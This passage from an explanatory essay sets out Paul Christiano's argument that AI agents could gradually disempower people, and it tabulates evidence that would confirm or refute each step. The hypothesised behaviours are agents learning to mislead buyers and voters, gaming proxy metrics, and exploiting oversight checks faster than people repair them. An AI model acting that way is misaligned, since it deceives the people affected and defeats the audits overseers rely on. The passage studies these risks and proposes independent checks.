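It also matters what people would lose control of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots, holds that deferring to an AI isn't inherently a problem. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If so, people without good AI assistants might lose control first,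 while those with them gain influence.

### Observations that would count

Several parts of the argument make predictions that researchers could check within a few years.

| Part of the argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error favors persuasion over truth | Agents trained on sales or votes mislead more as they improve, and penalties for lying cost them most of their gains | Agents trained with such penalties persuade nearly as well |
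| Proxies come apart from value | Revenue rises while fewer buyers say a year later that they are glad they bought | Both keep rising as companies optimize harder |
| Repairs fall behind | Each new check works for a shorter time, and only other AI systems can explain why it failed | People with AI assistance find new faults faster than agents exploit them |
| Competition punishes restraint | Companies that drop a profitable but harmful metric lose business and bring it back | They keep their customers, or shared rules hold |
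| Institutions stop needing people | Governments and companies respond less to people as they rely less on their work | They remain as responsive after extensive automation |

Christiano expects overall figures for income, safety and satisfaction to look good until late, so good figures would not be evidence against his argument. That makes the argument hard to refute, and a skeptic could fairly complain that it fits almost any statistics. A better test would compare the recorded figures with checks that the agents can't influence, such as visits by human inspectors to randomly chosen sites. A single gap would show only that a metric was flawed, as the police interviews did for CompStat. Christiano predicts that the gap will eventually grow as agents take over more of the work, even while companies add more sensors and audits.
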